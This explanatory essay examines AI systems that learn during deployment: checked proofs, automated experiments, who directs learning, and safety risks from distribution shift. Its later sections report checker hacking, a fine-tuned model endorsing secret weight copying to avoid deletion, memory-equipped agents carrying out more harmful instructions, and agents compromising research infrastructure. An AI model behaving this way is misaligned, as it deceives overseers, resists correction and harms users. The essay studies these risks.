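In September 2026 OpenAI announced the same model's best-known result, a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. The company said that the model needed 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the allegation is true, people had already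 done a large part of the learning, and the 88 hours do not include it.

### Does a checked proof count as new knowledge?

Real AI systems learn something when a checker accepts their proofs, though an ideal reasoner would not, because a theorem is an uncomputed fact. A model that is 60% sure of its proof can be almost certain once Lean accepts it, and if Lean rejects it, the model learns that it has to look for a mistake. Finding the proof also counts as learning under Gillen and Barnett's definition.

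Lean's verdict on a proof applies only to the statement someone wrote in Lean. In Epoch AI's test, the researchers fixed each statement in advance, and the checking software rejected proofs of any other statement. OpenAI's release had no such safeguard, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements match the original problems.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of the Navier–Stokes work in which Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, a mathematician who studies the paper would be learning an argument that Lean has not verified, even though Lean has verified the theorem.

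A checker also cannot establish whether a theorem answers the question people care about. In October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atoms, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private for about a month before its release. A blog post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, then objected that the committee had mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the text, and rejected supporters' claim that the work solves half of the official prize problem. More computer checking would not settle that disagreement, which is about what the problem requires.

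Learning that a conjecture is true also differs from learning the method that proved it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no immediate practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up a standard calculation in signal processing by so little that he does not expect anyone to use it soon. But he has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in the proofs once they understood them.

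Some manuscripts may take a while to understand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, and in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague found one of the papers unintelligible. But the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin was able to improve one result, an OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture on how many pairs among *n* points can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, the model had proved that the number of pairs can grow like *n* to some power greater than 1, without giving the power, and Sawin showed that 1.014 works.

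An AI system can do such work without retaining anything from it. A model does not have to carry a method from one problem to the next to score on Epoch AI's test, and Bloom deliberately chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another. Later models can still learn the proofs from their training data. Epoch AI has to guard against this because it would spoil the benchmark, but in research it would be a slow way to pass findings from earlier AI systems to later ones.

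### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that generative AI lacks something more basic than facts, the ability to tell which of its new ideas are good. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. A model that only generates can do only the first step, so in Sutton's words the novelty "flickers away and is lost".

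Suppose a model writes 1,000 candidate proofs, of which ten are correct, and it judges a proof correctly 90% of the time. It will accept nine of the ten correct proofs, but also 99 of the 990 wrong ones, so only 9 of the 108 proofs it accepts, or about 8%, will be right. A reliable proof checker would accept only the ten correct proofs, so the model could identify them all without needing better ideas.

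Adding a test answers Sutton's objection, as he says himself. He accepts that systems capable of "true creativity and true discovery" already exist, and he names AlphaGo, whose moves can be judged by whether they raise the chance of winning, AlphaProof, whose mathematics a computer can check, and Claude Code, which can run the programs it writes. TTT-Discover, which trained a model on a single problem by scoring its attempts, follows the same principle and also keeps the successful variations in the model's weights for the length of the run. Sutton's objection therefore applies to models that generate an answer without evaluating it, and developers no longer use AI that way for serious research.

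It is also uncertain how poor a model's own judgement is. More than half of the results in OpenAI's October release had no complete Lean proof. If Sutherland is right that most of them are correct or repairable, something other than a formal check must have separated them from the thousands of failed attempts. OpenAI has not published enough about its selection process to show whether the model, people or another test did this.

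In a contrary anecdote, the mathematician in Information Age asked an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about some of the results, and it called at least one of the high-profile ones a "serious hallucination". Either GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged a correct result, or the newer model produced a wrong one and OpenAI published it.

The reply to Sutton works best where answers can be tested easily and reliably. Lean can check a finished proof, but it cannot evaluate the choice of what to prove. Adamczewski and Bloom note that finding the right question is the harder part of much mathematical research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the statement of an important lemma than to prove it. In the laboratory sciences, even checking an answer can require a trial like the one for fish oil.

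### Experiments that supplied new facts

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

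If the group's account is right, people supplied much of what a model could not have known from its training. Claude may still have contributed an important idea. But to measure that contribution, somebody would have to compare what the group knew before and after it consulted Claude, and the announcement of a discovery doesn't give enough information to do that.

In *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), OpenAI describes a study with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks in which GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's automated laboratory to run. Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from cells, without keeping any cells alive. The amount of protein it produces depends on the proportions of many ingredients, which interact in ways that are hard to predict.

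GPT-5 proposed mixtures, robots prepared them and measured the protein, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures. The best reduced the cost of producing the protein by 40% compared with the previous best method.

GPT-5 knew general biochemistry from its training. People chose the goal, built the laboratory and gave the model a computer, a web browser and relevant papers. They also wrote software that checked whether the robots could carry out each proposed experiment. But nobody could tell the model in advance what an untested mixture would yield. Twenty ingredients at five possible concentrations each would give about 95 trillion mixtures, and 36,000 tests would cover only a tiny fraction of them. The model had to learn from the results of each round which mixtures to test next.

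This is a clear example of a system that needed facts no training set contained and got them by experiment. It supports the weak reading of Gillen and Barnett's claim. It is weaker evidence about new skills, because people had designed the laboratory and its procedures, and GPT-5 varied the recipe within them. The model could also use the results in later rounds without any change to its weights. OpenAI reported the improvement for one protein, so the best mixture might not work as well for others.

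It is also hard to say how much GPT-5's understanding of biochemistry contributed, because an ordinary optimisation program can search for good mixtures by trial and error too, without knowing what the ingredients do. Comparing the two on the same number of experiments would show how much the model's knowledge helped.

### Research without a clear test

A machine can measure protein yield, but in more open-ended research, a system also has to decide what would count as an answer and whether the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested this in two case studies. They took research questions from papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents should not have been able to recall the answers.

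The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The failures therefore point towards poor research judgement, such as a weak choice of experiment or a conclusion that the evidence does not support, rather than an inability to write or run the necessary software. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, and the original authors may have favoured approaches like their own, but they were also best placed to notice a superficial answer.

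In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's own figures show that more than half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed human intervention.

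That figure covers only tasks that succeeded, so it does not measure how often the agents failed despite help. It also does not show what kind of help they received. An agent that a researcher had to tell where to find a data set lacked a fact, while one that had to be told to stop pursuing a hopeless approach probably lacked judgement. These gaps need different remedies, since a better search tool could find the data set but would not help the agent decide when to give up.

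A direct test of whether an agent failed because it lacked information or because it lacked research skill would be to repeat the task and give the agent every fact that the human researchers had, but no advice. If it then succeeded, it had failed the first time because it lacked information. An agent that failed again would need to get better at research itself, and more reading might not be enough for that. Researchers may acquire this kind of judgement over years of seeing which projects work out, and leave most of it unwritten.

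## Who decides what the AI system learns, and what follows for safety?

An AI system that pursues a hopeless approach has chosen badly what to find out next. A person could make these choices for it. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett argue that this would be too slow on a large project, so the system will have to direct most of its own learning. They also think this makes its behavior harder to predict.

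### The case against a human director

A person who directs a system's learning has to notice when it lacks a fact or skill, and then either train it or tell it to learn. Gillen and Barnett point out that this person must know both what the problem requires and what the system is missing. They expect the system to notice a gap sooner than the person would, because it is doing the work and has access to its own knowledge. This argument is somewhat weaker for current models, which are often confident that they know facts they do not know.

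Gillen and Barnett add that some knowledge looks useful only in hindsight. Teachers struggle to explain why students will need mathematics, and a supervisor might turn down a topic that later proves essential. The AI system also lacks hindsight, but it can read about ten unpromising topics in the time a person takes to consider one.

As a compromise, the system could propose what to learn and a person could approve it. Gillen and Barnett write that if the person simply agrees without understanding the problem, the system is "using the human as a puppet". They think a naive attempt to keep people involved would most likely end up this way, though they grant that the person could still block something obviously harmful.

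A helper does not always need to understand the whole problem, though. Grossmann had no theory of gravity when he taught Einstein the geometry of curved spaces. Einstein could describe what he lacked well enough for Grossmann to find the right mathematics.

The argument about speed can be put in numbers. Suppose human decisions take up a fraction h of a project's original length, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

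1/(h + (1 − h)/k).

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If directing the learning takes 10% of the original time and the rest becomes 100 times faster, the whole project becomes only about nine times faster. For the thirtyfold speed-up that Gillen and Barnett have in mind, directing could take only about 2.4% of the original time. A project can therefore keep a human director and still reach that speed-up only if the decisions are few or quick. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already met a similar limit, with human code review becoming the bottleneck as its model Claude writes more code.

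### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that people at the company set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company also sorted its coding agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. That share is a poor measure of influence, because abandoning a line of research takes one sentence, while pursuing it takes thousands of lines of code.

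Agents make many of the smaller decisions. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Even if its researchers had done nothing but supervise, they could have given each hour of agent work only about 19 minutes of attention. OpenAI also reports that attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with technical problems, and that one of those teams has stopped holding them. Its staff say that agents are very good at such troubleshooting. An agent that traces a fault presumably chooses for itself which logs and manuals to read.

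Anthropic measures its progress on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at this level on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL5, it would also have to identify the problem and decide what work to do, which Anthropic has not seen in any area it measured. The company based these figures on internal records, such as Slack messages. It plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees', as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

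The scale doesn't record who chose what to learn. But an agent that works from a high-level prompt must choose many of its own searches and experiments, while a person has chosen the task and can stop it. Gillen and Barnett's prediction therefore fits the small steps of present research better than its overall direction. They were also writing about systems that speed up research far more than these companies claim theirs have.

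### From learning to distribution shift

Before developers release a model, they test how it behaves in many situations and train it further where they dislike the result. Gillen and Barnett argue that such checks lose force when the system goes on learning. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. While it works, the system acquires facts and skills that it did not have during training and testing.
2. The new skills let it do things it could not do before, and the new facts change what it expects its actions to achieve.
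3. It therefore considers plans unlike any that its training rewarded or punished.
4. Its choice among those plans depends on how its training generalises to unfamiliar cases, which the tests did not measure.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it now meets. The argument is that earlier tests are weaker evidence about the system's behaviour after such a shift, not that its behaviour will get worse. For example, a model that never broke into a computer during testing may have been unwilling or unable to. If it later learns how, its developers cannot tell from the test results which it was.

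Gillen and Barnett illustrate the problem with a chess program that developers train to win while keeping its bishops as far apart as possible. Training may put the rule about bishops only into the rough judgement that guides the program's search for good moves. When the program searches more deeply than it did in training, the search can override that judgement. If the program also learns as it plays, it may drop the rule entirely, because it wins more games without the rule.

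The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives an example closer to current products. A hypothetical programming assistant updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, its weights differ from those its developers evaluated. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue that assessors should stop treating such systems as frozen and evaluate how they change over time.

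That is hard to do before release. An agent's memories after months of work form chains of cause and effect that testers cannot easily invent, according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in the sequence *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and others. Testers could instead retest the agent at regular intervals, but this would be expensive.

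### A constraint that rests on a false belief

In Gillen and Barnett's clearest example, developers use reinforcement learning to train a system to solve difficult puzzles. The system could cheat by hacking the program that checks its solutions. Its overseers notice this and give it a low reward, hoping it will learn not to cheat. But training might instead give it a false belief, such as that the hack does not work. If it later learns that the hack works, it may start cheating.

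Suppose an AI system earns one point for each puzzle solution that a checker accepts. Honest work solves 60% of the puzzles, and a hack would fool the checker 90% of the time. One system wrongly believes the hack works only 5% of the time. It expects 0.05 points per puzzle from hacking and 0.6 from honest work, so it works honestly. A second system knows the true rate but treats cheating as a loss of two points. It expects 0.9 − 2 = −1.1 points from hacking, so it works honestly too. Their overseers see the same behaviour from both. Then both systems read the checker's documentation. The first corrects its estimate to 90% and begins to hack, while the second learns nothing new and keeps working honestly.

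Testers could catch the first system by telling it the truth before release and watching what it does. But this works only for beliefs the testers think of. They also cannot tell a system facts that nobody has discovered, and a research system is meant to discover some of those. Agents may actively look for facts about scoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that agents involved in a security breach seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

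Gillen and Barnett's example assumes that training can give a model a false belief. Researchers can do this deliberately. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes fine-tuning a model on generated texts that take a false statement for granted. In the example, though, the belief would have to arise through a different process, as a by-product of rewards.

The example also assumes that a changed belief changes behaviour. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* tested this by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-32B on 6,903 invented documents, which reported that in 2027 a respected research consortium had found the most advanced AI systems to be moral persons. The model then answered 50 questions about an AI that had stolen from its user. The share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost nothing to 38%, and describing the finding in the prompt raised the share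 further.

Next, an automated auditor held long conversations with the model in seven scenarios. In an interview about AI welfare, the model called itself a moral person, although the invented finding covered only certain later systems. In one run of that interview, it also endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion. In five workplace scenarios, including one about its own shutdown, it behaved much as it had before the fine-tuning. In the seventh scenario, faulty use of tools spoiled the comparison. The results are rough because each scenario had at most five runs, but they suggest that a new belief can change behaviour greatly in one setting and hardly at all in others that seem related.

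### Agents that grow less cautious with experience

Gillen and Barnett's inference does not require the weights to change, and experiments have found the same kind of drift in agents whose weights stay fixed. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. Software saved a summary of each experience and added the three most relevant summaries to the context window for each new task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured what share they carried out. With a memory built up in advance, that share rose for all seven models on all three safety tests, though some increases were small. On the household test, it rose from 30.1% to 39% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

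Models sometimes do worse simply because their input is longer. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues replaced the saved experience with extra detail in the instructions, keeping the total length the same. The table shows the percentage of harmful instructions that agents carried out on one of the web tests, this time with a memory that grew as they worked.

| Model | Without experience | With experience | With longer instructions instead |
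|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The content of the memories was therefore responsible. Summaries of successful tasks describe how to carry on and finish, and Zhao and colleagues think that this encourages an agent to act when it should refuse. They also looked at cases in which experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In up to 17% of these on the web test, and 18–39% on the household test, the experience mainly fixed a formatting problem that had stopped the agent from completing the task. Those agents had become more able to do harm without becoming more willing to do it. Greater willingness and greater ability both fit the second step of Gillen and Barnett's reasoning, but they call for different remedies. When the memory also included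 refusals, agents carried out fewer harmful instructions but refused more harmless ones.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent that worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and summarised the strategies it had used. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these summaries and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the summaries, it apparently neither refused nor succeeded. This result comes from one model with one kind of memory.

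The same researchers gave other agents hand-written records of past cases, with the feedback each had received. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot, following an approach that had earned good feedback before. Shao and colleagues also found that models trained on tasks they had created themselves gradually became less safe over 200 training steps. Fixing a model's weights therefore prevents drift from further training, but not drift from records of past cases.

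An AI system's opinions can also change as it reads and discusses. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and questions about safety. Grok 4's shifted by 27.2% on political issues after it read texts from the opposing side. A good scientist sometimes changes her mind after reading, so a shift is not a fault in itself, but developers tested the opinions the system held before the shift. The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may shift less.

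### Inspecting notes and inspecting weights

Subramani and colleagues consider learning much riskier when people cannot read what an AI system has learned and when nothing limits how far the system can change from the version developers tested. Both conditions are more likely when learning changes the system's weights.

A customer-service agent might notice that customers who get refunds leave better ratings. If it writes this down as a reason to offer refunds nobody asked for, a reviewer can find the note and delete it. If training stores the same lesson in the weights, the reviewer has to discover the habit by testing the agent and can remove it only by further training, which may change other behavior. Readable notes also let developers filter what an agent keeps, not just what it reads. This is useful if they left dangerous material out of its original training data, because an agent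 that learns in use could learn that material later.

A reviewer can read the notes and still miss the danger. Each experience in the memories that Zhao and colleagues studied was harmless, and a careful reader might have approved them all. The increase in harmful actions appeared only when the researchers tested the agents with the memories in place. Reviewers therefore need to repeat the safety tests as well as read the notes.

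Developers can undo both kinds of learning, but they can remove notes more precisely than they can reverse changes to the weights. They can delete one note and keep the rest, or delete all the notes and get back the model they tested, provided that its weights and tools have not changed. If they have changed the weights, they can go back to a saved copy, but they lose everything the model has learned since then. A LoRA adapter is in between, because developers can remove the whole adapter but cannot easily remove a single lesson from it.

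Notes are riskier than weights in one respect, because an agent can copy a text file far more easily. Subramani and colleagues worry that if many agents share one memory, an unwanted goal could spread from one to the others. An agent could also start new agents from the files that define its behaviour. Subramani and colleagues still prefer text on balance, and *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, from the same sequence, calls for research that would make text-based learning more competitive.

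Developers may not be able to keep to that preference, because it is unsettled how much notes can achieve. Subramani and colleagues think that readable notes may be enough for most office work, but that the hardest tasks, such as cancer research, could still require changes to the weights. If so, the learning that is easiest to inspect would be least adequate for the projects that Gillen and Barnett describe. The post suggests that companies might keep systems whose weights change for internal use and release only fixed copies that they have tested.

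### Does learning a fact change a goal?

An agent that learns the moisture content of a powder has no obvious reason to change its goals as a result. Gillen and Barnett need a further assumption to connect learning to changed goals, for instance that a constraint rests on a false belief or that the system's goals depend on what it observes. They expect trouble because training leaves many such possibilities open and nothing in particular pushes a system's goals closer to the intended ones as it learns. Their argument shows that goals could change, but not how likely this is.

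Subramani and colleagues describe another route, in which an agent that aims to be helpful and harmless finds that these goals sometimes conflict. It might decide that one outranks the other and save that conclusion for later sessions, whereas a model without lasting memory would forget it. They acknowledge that several other researchers disagree about whether agents will reflect on their goals in this way.

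The memory experiments measured actions, so they do not settle whether the agents' goals changed. Zhao and colleagues' agents may have kept the same goals and simply followed the examples they were given. When the researchers removed the saved experience from the context window, the rate of harmful actions returned to roughly its old level, which suggests that the change was superficial. Even so, any harmful help the agents gave while the experience was in context would be just as bad for the user.

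### Sources, updates and resets

People can limit what a system learns without choosing each fact. They can restrict which sources it searches, approve experiments that involve dangerous materials, and hold back a change to the weights until the new version has passed the old safety tests. People can run those tests without understanding the science, which partly avoids the problem of the human puppet. The tests also take less time than approving every search. By Amdahl's law, a check that takes an hour a week slows a project far less than one that interrupts every step.

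People already delegate much of this work. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them. Anthropic intends these systems to catch gradual changes in behaviour as well as immediate threats. Their success depends largely on other AI programs, because people see so little of the activity.

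Developers can also stop the training altogether. After discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it further restricted work on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but increased use by other models made up for about 85% of the drop, so the total amount of training was nearly unchanged.

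If the weights are frozen, developers can still delete all the agent's notes as a last safeguard. On a project that lasts years, doing so would throw away the learning that made the system useful. Developers could instead keep the measured values and checked proofs, and delete only the agent's accounts of how it did the work. Zhao and colleagues traced most of the harm to such accounts, so a memory that held only results might be safer. They did not test such a memory, and the agent would have to relearn how to get those results.
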